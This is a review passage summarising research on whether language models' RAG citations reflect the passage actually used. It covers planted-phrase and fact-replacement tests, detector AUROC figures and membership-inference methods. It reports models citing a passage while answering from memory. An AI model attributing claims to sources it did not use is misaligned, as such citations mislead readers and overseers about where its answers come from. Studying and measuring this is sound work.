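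Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

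The control matters most when the altered document is one the model already cites for another claim. In that case, the model cited the document somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with words planted and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words don't explain the high rate. For relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, so the planted words caused the change. There, the citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are well below 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim and not just those where the phrase reappeared, though the models also differ.

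Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so citing it might count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this interpretation fits. The test also can't show that an answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger's role in the right article and then matched its sentence to the wrong passage.

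Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse, following the planted words 3.0 percentage points more often on the web questions. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more but could have missed a smaller one, and the agents had to use passages chosen for them instead of running their own searches. Rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to cite the passage it used, so Khan and Bhuyan propose planting phrases during training and penalising the model when its citation follows them. They haven't tried this. It would teach a model to ignore planted words, but the model could still answer from memory and choose its citation by a less obvious cue.

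### Replacing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether answers came from memory. They worked with six open models and 800 questions from a set based on Wikipedia, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and skips the case if the question also contains it.
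3. The software replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.
5. If it gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory.

When the researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the retrieved passages, for example, a Qwen model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model repeated the false date. The second answer is absurd, but it accurately reflects the cited passages.

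The researchers excluded answers that gave neither number, which were between 19% and 24% of cases. The table shows results for the claims they could decide.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
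| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in telling which source a model had used. Larger Qwen models tended to draw a larger share of their claims from memory, but the Llama model had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

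The percentages depend on how far the replacement year is from the original. For the 7B Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved years by two to five, 8.2% in the main test, which moved them by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200. Abbas and colleagues accept that a model may use a passage and still reject an impossible date, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible claims. They consider the small changes the fairest test.

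An earlier version of the method left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the measured rates. With the corrected method, three people judged 116 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority view matched the label 83% of the time.

These rates measure only how often models answer from memory when a passage contradicts it. They don't measure how often models rely on memory in ordinary use, when the passages haven't been altered. If memory and passage agree, the model may draw on both, and it might answer from memory much more often than when the two conflict.

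### Why checking support doesn't help

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify which claims came from memory without asking the question again. They started with a standard support check, in which a classifier estimates how strongly a passage implies a claim. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance, and three other classifiers did little better.

They argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary use, since a passage that names Berlin as the capital supports the claim however the model arrived at it. But it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from every passage. For the 7B Qwen model, none of the 35 claims from memory matched the number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did.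 A simple text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the classifier rated the claims from memory as slightly better supported.

The chance-level scores therefore seem to show mainly that these classifiers overlook wrong dates. A better classifier would do well on the altered passages but still fail in ordinary use, when the passage and the model's memory agree.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

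A more promising method runs the model twice on the same answer, once with the passages and once without them. If the model gives "1037" a high probability without the passages, it probably learned the date in training. If the probability jumps from almost nothing to 90% when the passages are present, the date probably came from them.

The table shows how well several methods separated claims from memory from claims based on the passages, averaged over the six models.

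| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in predictions at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Drop in the claim's probability when one passage is removed | 0.61 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

Focusing on the number helps because the other words in a sentence give little information about where the number came from. In practice, a detector wouldn't be given the number to check. When the researchers had it score every number in an answer from the 7B Qwen model and use the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

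Predictions made with the passages present were useless on their own, because when a passage contains the date, the model is confident of that date whether or not it already knew it. The same problem may limit probes that read a model's hidden states as it writes from retrieved text, although Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities.

A deeper weakness of the comparison with and without passages is that it measures what the model knew rather than what it used. The 7B Qwen model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims. Of these, 13.2% counted as coming from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims where it couldn't. Knowing the answer made the use of memory more than four times as likely, but the model still followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 claims. Among those 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.65.

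### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even an AUROC of 0.79 doesn't make a detector useful when few claims come from memory. Take the 7B Qwen model's rate of 8.2%, and suppose a detector catches 70% of the claims from memory but also flags 25% of the others. Out of 1,000 claims, it would produce these results:

| | From memory | From the passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 230 | 287 |
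| Not flagged | 25 | 688 | 713 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Only 57 of the 287 flagged citations are misleading, so there are about four false alarms for every correct flag. By Abbas and colleagues' break-even rule, such flags are worth having only if a missed case does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

A stricter detector would flag fewer claims and be right more often, but in the tests it still wasn't right often enough. The best result was on the 14B Qwen model, where 45% of the flags were right. If both kinds of mistake count as equally harmful, flagging needs 50% to be worthwhile, so it brought no improvement on any of the six models.

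It seems reasonable to treat a missed case as worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm only sends a reader to check a good source. If a missed case is three times as harmful, flagging cuts total harm by 32% on the 14B Qwen model, 7% on the 1.5B Qwen model and 3% on Llama, but doesn't reduce it on the other three models. The largest cut was 46%, on the 14B model, with a missed case counted as five times as harmful and 35% of claims flagged.

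### Whether the document was in the training data

In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (May 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues drew on research on reality monitoring in people. They gave nine open models short Wikipedia passages to continue and recorded the hidden states with and without the passage in the context window. They reduced the difference at each selected layer to a single number, then used a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

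The method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the models, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached at most 0.60. The results changed by at most 0.06 when the researchers compared passages on similar topics, and the method also worked on a set of books.

The labels are questionable, however. Yu and colleagues counted passages from before March 2017 as seen in training and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. The models came out several years later, so their training data probably included many of the newer articles too. The classifier may therefore have learned to tell older articles from newer ones. It did no better than chance on another set of Wikipedia text with a different split. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where the two groups of text came from.

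Even with perfect labels, the method wouldn't show which source a model used, as Yu and colleagues stress. A model can answer from a passage in its context window even if it also saw that passage in training. It can also answer from memory when the passage is new, because it may have learned the same fact from another document. The results from Abbas and colleagues suggest how large the gap between what a model saw in training and what it uses could be. Being able to state a fact without help is stronger evidence of memory than having seen a document in training, yet the 7B Qwen model followed the altered passage for 87% of the facts it could already state.

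### Models that object to a passage

Sometimes a model's answer shows that a passage differs from the model's memory, even though the question didn't ask for a comparison. Abbas and colleagues changed the year in the passages to 2029, then asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired. The 14B Qwen model's answer gave the date as 20 December 2029, cited two passages, and included a note that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

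The researchers counted answers that gave both the false number and the true one and also objected to the source. The 14B model did this in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. Llama did it five times, the 7B Qwen model once, and the smaller models never. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading the 14B model's answers. But a count that ignored phrasing also showed a gap. Among the cases the basic test couldn't decide, 58% of the 14B model's answers contained both numbers, compared with 16% of the 7B model's.

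About four fifths of the model's objections concerned ordinary years that conflicted with its stored information, rather than impossible dates. When the researchers moved years by only two to five, the model still objected in 43 cases.

The most useful behaviour in the study, for a reader, is when the model gives the passage's date, cites the passage, and adds a different date from memory. Such an answer attributes each date to a separate source, and a reader can check at least the part about the passage. But the model does this only when its memory and the passage disagree. In the Berlin example they agree, so a reader can't tell from the answer which source the model used.

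Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out. To train this, a developer could replace facts in a retrieved passage, then reward the model for writing "from passage 2" when its answer changes with the passage and "from memory" when it doesn't. The resulting labels would describe where an answer came from, which support scores can't do. They would be imperfect, because a model may ignore a passage that contradicts its memory but rely on the same passage when it looks right. Small, plausible changes would reduce this problem. Developers should also test the trained model on unaltered passages about invented facts, where every correct answer must have come from the passage.
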